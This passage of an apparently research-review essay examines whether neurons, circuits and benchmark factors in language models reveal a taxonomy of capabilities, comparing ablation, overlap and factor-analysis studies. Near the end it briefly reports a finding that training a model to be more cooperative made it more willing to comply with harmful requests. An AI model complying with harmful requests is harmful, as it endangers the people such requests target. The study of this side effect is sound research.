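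None of these controls accounts for the type of answer each task requires. Nearly all the arithmetic tasks end in a number, and seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, with two worked examples before the question. Han and colleagues measured neurons at the last position before the answer, where a model may be preparing a particular type of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with two tasks that both require a yes or no answer, because the components they share might combine evidence or might only produce the answer. Formal reasoning includes tasks that end in numbers, words and logical formulas, so answer type can't explain that whole domain. A good test for the physical and social domains would be to put all the problems in one template with the same two possible answers.

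### How sharp are the divisions?

The contrast between domains depends on how many neurons each list contains:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 |

Longer lists overlap more by chance, but random lists of 5 per cent would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent, so chance explains only part of the change. Han and colleagues infer that specialisation is concentrated in the most influential neurons, which fits the numbers. This means that each domain has a small set of specialised neurons, surrounded by many weaker ones that several domains share, so the model is not divided into four separate parts.

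The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Substituting activations from the other version of a problem pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average activations instead in one of the 32-billion-parameter models, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains were even smaller, so the pattern held. But the headline loss of 25.9 points reflects how much misleading activations in these neurons can harm performance, which is more than the model would lose without the neurons.

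### What this method could not find

Han and colleagues chose the tasks to represent four known brain networks and assigned each task to one of them. They acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a scanner, so some assignments are predictions about which network a task engages. If a scanner showed that one of the physical tasks mainly engages the multiple demand network, the agreement between models and brains would change even though the models stayed the same.

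The experiment is therefore a fair test of a human scheme, and the scheme did well. But like the brain studies, it could not by itself reveal a category that nobody had put in. It would also miss an ability that all 46 tasks require equally, because that ability wouldn't distinguish them. To add a new category, a researcher would have to write minimal pairs for it, and so would already need a fairly good idea of what it is. Yu and colleagues' neuron modules avoid that requirement, though they still depend on the choice of texts. Within Han's own data, the best place to look for something unexpected is among the tasks that fell in the wrong cluster.

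Han and colleagues conclude more broadly that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. Brains might separate functions to save energy, but that wouldn't explain modularity in language models, because their training doesn't penalise active neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that both systems need to keep different computations from interfering with each other. This is plausible, but the six models are weak evidence for a universal rule, because all are transformers, the standard design for language models, and all learned from text written by people whose brains have these networks.

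### Is grammar separate from other uses of language?

Hanna and colleagues tested a simpler division, between formal and functional linguistic competence, and found only a partial separation. The distinction comes from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which associates formal competence, the ability to get the form of language right, with the human language network. Functional competence is the ability to use language for other purposes, such as reasoning or recalling facts. "Formal" here refers to grammar and words, whereas Han's formal reasoning is mathematics, logic and code.

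They compared five formal tasks with five functional ones, such as remembering which box contains an apple, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. The circuits consisted of connections between feed-forward blocks and attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. To test a circuit, they gave everything outside it the activations from an alternative input and computed

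faithfulness = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the whole model's performance, m_C is its performance with only the circuit intact, and m₀ is its performance on the alternative input.

Formal tasks shared little of their circuitry, which suggests that models don't have a single language network. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Hanna and colleagues then tested how well one task's circuit could do another task. The median faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovered, was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between the two kinds. Clustering tasks by this measure put the five formal tasks together, even though faithfulness between them was low.

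These results differ less from Han's than their conclusions suggest. Han's language tasks overlapped by 9.9 per cent, which is lower than Hanna's figure for formal tasks. The studies differ mainly in overlap with other kinds of task, which was 1.0 per cent for Han's language tasks and 11 per cent for Hanna's formal ones. Han and colleagues counted only the most influential neurons, while Hanna and colleagues included whatever was needed to preserve most of the performance. When Han's lists included the top 5 per cent of neurons, overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them, almost the same as Hanna's 15 and 11. The two studies used different units, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it shows that the choice of threshold alone could make a clear division look faint.

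The tasks and models also differ. Three of Han's eight language tasks test agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "those". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also found common units across kinds of agreement. Hanna's formal tasks had less in common, ranging from pronouns to the fact that roses are flowers. Han's models were also much larger and had been trained to follow instructions. Running both analyses on the same models and tasks would show which of these differences matters most.

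### Circuits reused for unlike tasks

Both studies found parts that dissimilar tasks share, and such reuse needn't follow human categories. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in a medium-sized version of GPT-2. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must supply "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one.

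A psychologist might classify these tasks differently, but they share 25 of the 32 most important attention heads, or 78 per cent. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word, uses it to direct attention, and copies a word from the attended position. The first task also uses heads that suppress the wrong name. These heads were active in the second task but did not help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to work as they do in the first task, accuracy on the second rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. This is strong evidence that the tasks share a procedure as well as components. "Copy the right item from a list" is a plausible entry in a taxonomy, although it was not derived from any brain network.

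Shared components are usually weaker evidence than this. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks and then from single neurons. With the larger components, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second extraction method. Even the circuits for addition and school science questions shared most of their components. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every feed-forward block. These components may perform functions that all tasks need, so sharing them doesn't show that two tasks are alike.

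Neurons were much more specific to a task. Removing a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's, which agrees with Han's results and helps explain why researchers who use larger units see less separation. But Li and Subramani also found that the neurons varied greatly between examples of the same task. Those that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit. Sparse features were only slightly more consistent in the one model where they were tested. Han and colleagues added up scores over all examples, so some neurons on their lists may matter a lot for a few problems and very little for the rest.

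The same component can have different functions in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that a reused attention head often produces different outputs for different tasks. Klein raised the same problem about brain regions.

Conversely, a model can split one human category into several. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent with digits, 36.4 per cent in English, 17.9 per cent in Spanish and 6.8 per cent in Italian. The top 1 per cent of neurons for digits overlapped with those for English words by 14.5 per cent, but with those for Italian words by only 6.9 per cent. At the same cut-off, Han's average overlap was 9.8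 per cent within domains and 4.7 per cent across them, so the overlap between digits and Italian words falls about midway between the two.

Models whose circuits for digits and English words overlapped more were usually better at the sums in English. A given model was also more likely to answer a problem correctly when the problem engaged its digit neurons. It almost always failed when a problem barely engaged them, but engaging them didn't guarantee success. De Varda and colleagues caution that using the same neurons doesn't prove that a model uses the same procedure.

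## Would such groups amount to a taxonomy of capabilities free of human labels?

Such groups do not yet amount to a taxonomy of capabilities free of human labels. Algorithms have grouped neurons and features without seeing any labels, but researchers introduced human categories when they chose the texts, named the groups or scored the results. Few of the groups have been shown in tests to reflect what a model can do rather than the subject of the text it is processing. Other researchers look for capabilities without examining a model's internals, starting from benchmark scores, the demands of individual questions or lists of abilities from psychology.

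### Where human categories enter

Four of the main studies followed the same five steps. The table shows what people supplied at each one.

| Step | Beam and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing inputs | Articles about psychologists' experiments, and 1,683 psychological terms | Equal numbers of texts from seven categories | Benchmarks for 45 capabilities named in research papers | 46 tasks chosen to match four brain networks |
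| Choosing units | 118 structures from an anatomical atlas | Neurons, without labels | Sparse features, without labels | Neurons with the most influence on each task's answers |
| Grouping | By the terms associated with each structure | By activity | By activity and layer, with ratings of the descriptions helping to set the number of groups | By neurons that tasks share, with the number of groups set to four |
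| Naming | A rule picked one of the terms | A language model summarised the most active texts | A language model used active texts and the mix of benchmarks | Researchers named the domains in advance |
| Scoring | Predicting terms from brain activity and the reverse | Predicting the seven categories | Effects on the benchmarks, and similarity of descriptions | Agreement with the four domains, and ablation |

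Beam's study used psychological terms even in the grouping step, while Yu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used algorithms that received no labels at that step.

These methods come close to being free of human labels in the grouping step, but all four studies used labels to choose at least some of their inputs. Shilov and colleagues came closer to avoiding this by using ten million passages from ordinary sources, but they also added passages chosen to bring out known behaviours.

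Yu and colleagues used 1,200 texts from each of seven categories, so a seventh of every neuron's profile came from coding. If they had drawn all 8,400 texts from a source in which 1 per cent of texts are about code, two neurons that differ only on code would differ on 84 texts rather than 1,200. The algorithm would then probably group them together. Equal sampling therefore makes it much easier to find a module for each category.

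Random sampling has its own bias towards whatever people write about most. Finding security flaws in software is rare in ordinary text but may be one of the capabilities people most want to know about, so researchers will have to judge which inputs matter. They could check how much this judgement affects the result by repeating the analysis with one category left out. If a programming module appears only when the texts include a coding category, the taxonomy depends on that category, even though researchers never gave the algorithm its name.

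The choice of units can also change the taxonomy, even when no labels are used. Li and Subramani found that any two tasks in the Gemma 2 models shared 62 to 100 per cent of their components under one extraction method when circuits consisted of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The circuits for Boolean logic and for working out who received an object were identical. With single neurons, the overlap between tasks was at most 19 per cent in any model, except for two tests of school science. A taxonomy based on large components could therefore treat logic and identifying a recipient as one capability, while one based on neurons would separate them.

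Even with neutral inputs and units, a method might find familiar categories, because the models learned from text in which people distinguish law from cooking. The method still wouldn't be circular, because an algorithm that recovered human categories without being given them would provide evidence that the model uses them.

### Does a human name undo the gain?

Naming a group after it has been identified doesn't change which neurons belong to it. The name is a hypothesis about what the group does, and it can be wrong even if the group is real. Researchers could give each group a permanent identifier, as the Gene Ontology does for its entries, and replace a name such as "role-playing" if new tests showed that the neurons respond to dialogue.

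Names are a bigger problem when they influence the groups themselves. Sun and colleagues, for example, used ratings of the descriptions to help choose the number of parcels. This favours parcels that are easy to describe in a sentence, but there is no reason to expect that of every useful group.

The best way to keep human labels from limiting the taxonomy is to define the groups before naming them, then test each name on new inputs. A group that nobody can name should stay in the taxonomy if it helps to predict what the model can do. It would be less useful to people, who couldn't easily think of new tasks to try it on, but deleting it would again restrict the taxonomy to groups that people can name.

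### Topic and capability

A biography of a mathematician, a correct proof and a proof with a mistake are all about mathematics. A model can recognise that subject without being able to write the proof or find the mistake. Neurons active on all three texts might represent the subject, contribute to mathematical reasoning, or do both.

Activity averaged over texts can't separate these possibilities. Yu and colleagues tested whether their modules could predict a text's category, which tests for topic. Sun and colleagues used benchmarks, but recorded activity while the model read answers it might not have been able to produce. This is a reasonable way to collect response profiles, but it doesn't show whether the model has the capability a benchmark tests.

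Han and colleagues came closer, because they measured each neuron's influence on the answer and kept only problems where the model got both versions right. The neurons they identified therefore contributed to correct answers. But because the study left out failures, its comparison doesn't show whether those neurons are more engaged when the model succeeds than when it fails.

The arithmetic study by de Varda and colleagues does show this, and all its problems were arithmetic. Whenever a model solved at least 30 of the sums written in words in a given language, the solved sums engaged its digit neurons (those that matter most for sums in digits) more strongly than the unsolved ones. The correlation between engagement and success was significant in 12 of 13 models for English (median across models 0.38), 11 for Spanish (0.32) and 9 for Italian (0.29).

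In one of their control experiments, they identified the neurons from digit problems that the models couldn't solve, and engagement of those neurons no longer predicted success in other formats. Neurons can therefore affect a model's answer without being the ones it needs to do the task well. A map of activity during a benchmark should include the model's score, or readers may mistake activity during failure for evidence of an ability.

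### Four tests for a capability

If a group of neurons or features corresponds to a capability, it should pass four tests:

- How strongly a task engages the group should predict success on tasks that researchers did not use to find it.
- Removing the group should damage the tasks that need the capability and largely spare the others. The damage should exceed what removing an equally active group of the same size causes.
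- Training on some of those tasks should improve the rest, and strengthening the group should improve all of them.
- Other models with the capability should have a group that does the same job.

No single test is enough to establish what a group does. A group that handles spelling might be necessary for every written task, so removing it would impair the model's performance in mathematics, but this would not show that the group performs mathematics. A group might also predict success only because it reflects the model's confidence.

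In the table, a dash marks a test without a reported result.

| Groups | Predicts success | Fails as a unit | Improves as a unit | Recurs across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules of Yu and colleagues | Predicts only the kind of text | – | – | Similar scores in three sizes of one model, but no matching of modules |
| Parcels of Sun and colleagues | Helps to detect false answers | Partly, but the same kind of evidence chose the links | – | About half of the matched pairs had identical functions |
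| Domains of Han and colleagues | – | Yes, with the weakest evidence for social reasoning | – | Yes, in six models |
| Small groups of Shilov and colleagues | – | Yes, on some passages | – | One model only |
| Digit neurons of de Varda and colleagues | Yes, for the same sums in new formats | Supported by direct replacement of activity | – | The relation held in most of 13 models |

The domains have the best evidence from ablation, and the digit neurons have the best evidence of prediction, but both sets of neurons were selected using tasks that people chose. The modules' grouping step used no labels, but so far they have the least evidence that they are capabilities.

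Sun and colleagues also used parcel activity to predict how closely a model would imitate individual people in five experiments on memory and decision-making. Correlations ranged from 0.213 for a gambling task to 0.598 for long-term memory. These results connect parcels with behaviour across several tasks, but imitation doesn't measure success at those tasks, because imitating a person includes reproducing that person's mistakes.

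Researchers can't check whether a group recurs in another model by matching neuron numbers, since neuron 500 in one model has no special connection with neuron 500 in another. Han and colleagues instead compared which pairs of tasks shared the most neurons in each model. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.70, where 1 means that the pairs are in the same order. The rankings of damage from ablation agreed less well, at 0.59, but still far better than chance. Models can also differ in structure without differing in function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats this as a general problem for comparing circuits, and also cites earlier research in which similar repetitive behaviour came from different computations. Researchers should therefore match groups by their effects as well as their members.

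Training is the least explored test. Bhandari and colleagues retrained the components associated with certain skills and found no clear advantage over retraining random ones. Hunter, Terry and colleagues ran a more systematic experiment in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), but they studied propensities (tendencies such as power-seeking or cooperation) rather than capabilities. They increased one of 24 propensities at a time in three models and measured the effect on the others, which typically changed by about a quarter as much as the target.

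Which propensities changed together depended on the training method. When they trained a model to imitate example answers, the side effects on other propensities correlated at 0.71 with those of the same training in other models. The correlation with the side effects of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for showing the propensity, was only 0.42. They ran each combination once, so some of the difference may be noise. But if capabilities behave the same way, saying that a group "improves as a unit" will mean little unless researchers specify the kind of training.

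### Factors from benchmark scores

Instead of recording activity, researchers can put models in the rows of a table and benchmarks in the columns, with a score in each cell. Factor analysis then approximates each model's standardised scores as

score(m, b) = a(b, 1) × F(m, 1) + a(b, 2) × F(m, 2) + … + error

where F(m, 1) is model m's level on the first factor and a(b, 1) is how much benchmark b depends on it. Suppose a benchmark has loadings of 0.8 and 0.3 on two factors, and a model has levels of 1.5 and −1. The model's predicted score is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1, or 0.9 standard deviations above average. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this use of methods from human testing as a mathematical analogy and not a cognitive one.

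Early studies disagreed about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three across 29 models and 27 tasks, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests. A single factor fitted poorly, so Ilić and Gignac used a general factor shared by all the tests and added a narrower one. The general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

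Later studies mostly confirm a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3 per cent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They predicted hidden scores best when they used two factors. All 133 benchmarks loaded in the same direction on the first factor, which roughly ranks models by overall strength. The second separates long-context and coding benchmarks from web-search tasks and competition mathematics.

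These two factors are useful for predicting benchmark scores, with a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores. For 27 models, predictions based only on data from before each model's release and five of its own scores had an error of 4.83 points on the model's other scores. But the method needs other models' scores on the same benchmark, so it can't be used to predict how a model will do on a kind of task that no model has been tested on.

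We also can't infer how many capabilities a model has from the number of factors. Two benchmarks might each require ten skills, with none in common. If a small model has three skills from each set, a medium one has six and a large one has nine, scores on the two benchmarks will be perfectly correlated, and factor analysis will find one factor. Ablation could separate the two sets, because removing one set would lower scores on only one benchmark. The two factors of Zeng and Papailiopoulos are therefore compatible with the four domains of Han and colleagues, because the factors summarise differences between models, while the domains describe divisions within each model. Eisenberg's dimensions of self-regulation had the same limitation as the factors, since they described how people differ.

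Model size is an obvious reason for skills to improve together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), the largest factor in 19 reasoning tasks explained 72 per cent of the shared variance and seemed to reflect model size. Kearns proposed a statistical model that includes size explicitly and found two large factors instead, which explained 41 and 36 per cent.

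The thesis presents this as a benefit of separating size from capability, but its own comparison suggests that the dominant factor disappeared because the new model also converts scores to log odds, which spreads out scores close to 0 or 100 per cent. A version with that conversion but without size found almost the same factors, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The new factors are also not independent of size, which accounts for 38 and 55 per cent of the variation in the two largest. In Kearns's test on held-out tasks, average prediction error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

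The strength of the general factor depends on which tests and models researchers include. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks from human psychology, and the first component explained only 39 per cent of the variance. This component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Controlling for size reduced its share to 27 per cent but still left two dimensions. The second dimension was unstable under resampling of the model families, so it would be a poor basis for a taxonomy.

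Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers train specialised reasoning models. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64 per cent for those from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, so this is very weak evidence of a trend. Krakauer also notes that later models were better than early ones at everything, which inflates correlations between tests when all periods are combined.

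A factor may not belong to the model alone. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed 54 agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools and carries out steps through software called a harness. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, the first component explained 67.1 per cent of the variance and reflected the model's capability, while the second explained 10.1 per cent and reflected the harness. Clustering the model's neurons could never reveal the second component, though it affects what the whole system can do.

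### Rating what each question demands

A benchmark's average score hides large differences between its questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates individual questions on 18 human-written scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual and how long a task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with detailed descriptions and examples of the levels. A question about where someone with a false belief will look for a marble might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

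A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right. For each level, they used only questions whose demands on the other scales were no higher, so that a hard history question wouldn't lower a model's logic score.

This separates topic from capability better than most groupings of neurons do. A chemistry question can require a lot of knowledge and hardly any reasoning, or the reverse. A single general score would also hide differences between the models' profiles. Knowledge depended mainly on model size, while models trained to write out their reasoning were better at logic, quantitative problems and, surprisingly, questions about other people's minds. That last result rests on only about 300 questions.

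Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for each model to predict its success from the ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The average area under the curve was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but slightly lower, 0.79, on new ones. The advantage of the ratings was larger on new benchmarks. A taxonomy of capabilities should make this kind of prediction, and none of the groups derived from internal activity has yet been tested so broadly.

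However, the scales come entirely from people, and good predictions don't show that there are 18 capabilities. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set. Some may measure general difficulty in different ways, and the ratings on different scales are moderately correlated. This hardly matters in practice. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small sets of test questions, which according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos makes evaluation 18 times cheaper, with an average error of 2.9 per cent.

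### Lists from psychology and tasks from models

Psychologists already have a detailed taxonomy of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrower abilities at the bottom. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues based a definition of artificial general intelligence on this theory. As Krakauer summarizes it, an AI meets the definition if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of an adult with a good education. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework also starts from the study of human cognition.

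These lists use human labels, and for some purposes they should. A list of human abilities is a sensible checklist for comparing an AI with a person. It can also show what existing tests leave out. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that common benchmarks require little verbal expression or social understanding.

It is less clear that the list describes how a model's abilities are organised. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises correlations between people's test scores, and models' scores may correlate differently. *CogBattery* compared these correlations in people and models for five tasks. In people, correlations between tasks in the same psychological group were 0.158 higher than those between other tasks, while in models they were 0.022 lower. But the uncertainty was large enough that people and models might not differ.

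A task can also require different abilities from a person and a machine. Sun and colleagues give the example of a memory test in which a person has to store information and recall it later. A language model may still have the original text in its context window (the text it can read while answering) and only need to find the right part. A low score would then have a different explanation for the model than for a person. Zhou and colleagues left working memory and processing speed out of their scales because they considered these human categories uninformative for AI.

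*Benchmark Profiling* (2025) links the psychological list of abilities to a model's weights. A language model wrote 2,000 test questions for each ability, and the researchers used gradients to find the weights that mattered most for each set. The clusters were distinct but overlapped, as the researchers expected, because the abilities are correlated in people. This method could show which abilities a benchmark requires. But the clusters depend on human labels, because each was found using questions written for an ability already on the list.

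In all four studies in the first table, people's categories entered through the choice of tasks. Lu, Hu and Clune proposed in 2025 that one language model invent tests for another. This removes the fixed list of tasks, but human language still has an influence, because the model that writes the tests learned from human text and may keep to familiar subjects. The approach might be most useful combined with label-free grouping. One model could propose a wide range of tasks, and an algorithm could group them by the neurons that success depends on.

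### Do the routes lead to the same groups?

The closest comparison so far concerns propensities rather than capabilities. Hunter and colleagues applied factor analysis to the changes in behaviour they had produced and found that three groups of traits accounted for about half the variance. When they separately compared six behavioural factors with the models' activations, only one reappeared. So a factor in behaviour need not correspond to one in the activations, perhaps because several internal changes can produce the same behaviour.

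Hunter and colleagues also tested whether human psychology predicts which propensities change together. Correlations between human personality traits only moderately predicted the side effects of imitation training (0.32). Training a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what the human correlations suggest. These results are a reason not to assume that relations between human traits also hold in models, even when the traits have the same names.

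For capabilities, the nearest thing to a comparison is a small part of the arithmetic study. De Varda and colleagues tested how well several measures explained which sums Llama-3.1-8B got right. Engagement of the digit neurons did at least as well as two classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. But a much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, did as well or better:

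| Format | Variation explained by digit neurons (%) | Variation explained by uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Spanish | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| Italian | 6.0 | 11.1 |

The neurons still provided information that uncertainty did not. Uncertainty is probably the better place to start for someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, but the neurons are more useful for understanding why a model fails in Italian.

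A full comparison would test every method on the same models and the same unfamiliar tasks. Researchers would predict which questions each model gets right using its benchmark factors, the questions' rated demands, the engagement of label-free groups, and the model's own uncertainty. They would then remove the groups and check whether the predicted tasks fail together. If the label-free groups predicted better than the other measures and passed this ablation test, there would be a good case for treating them as capabilities.
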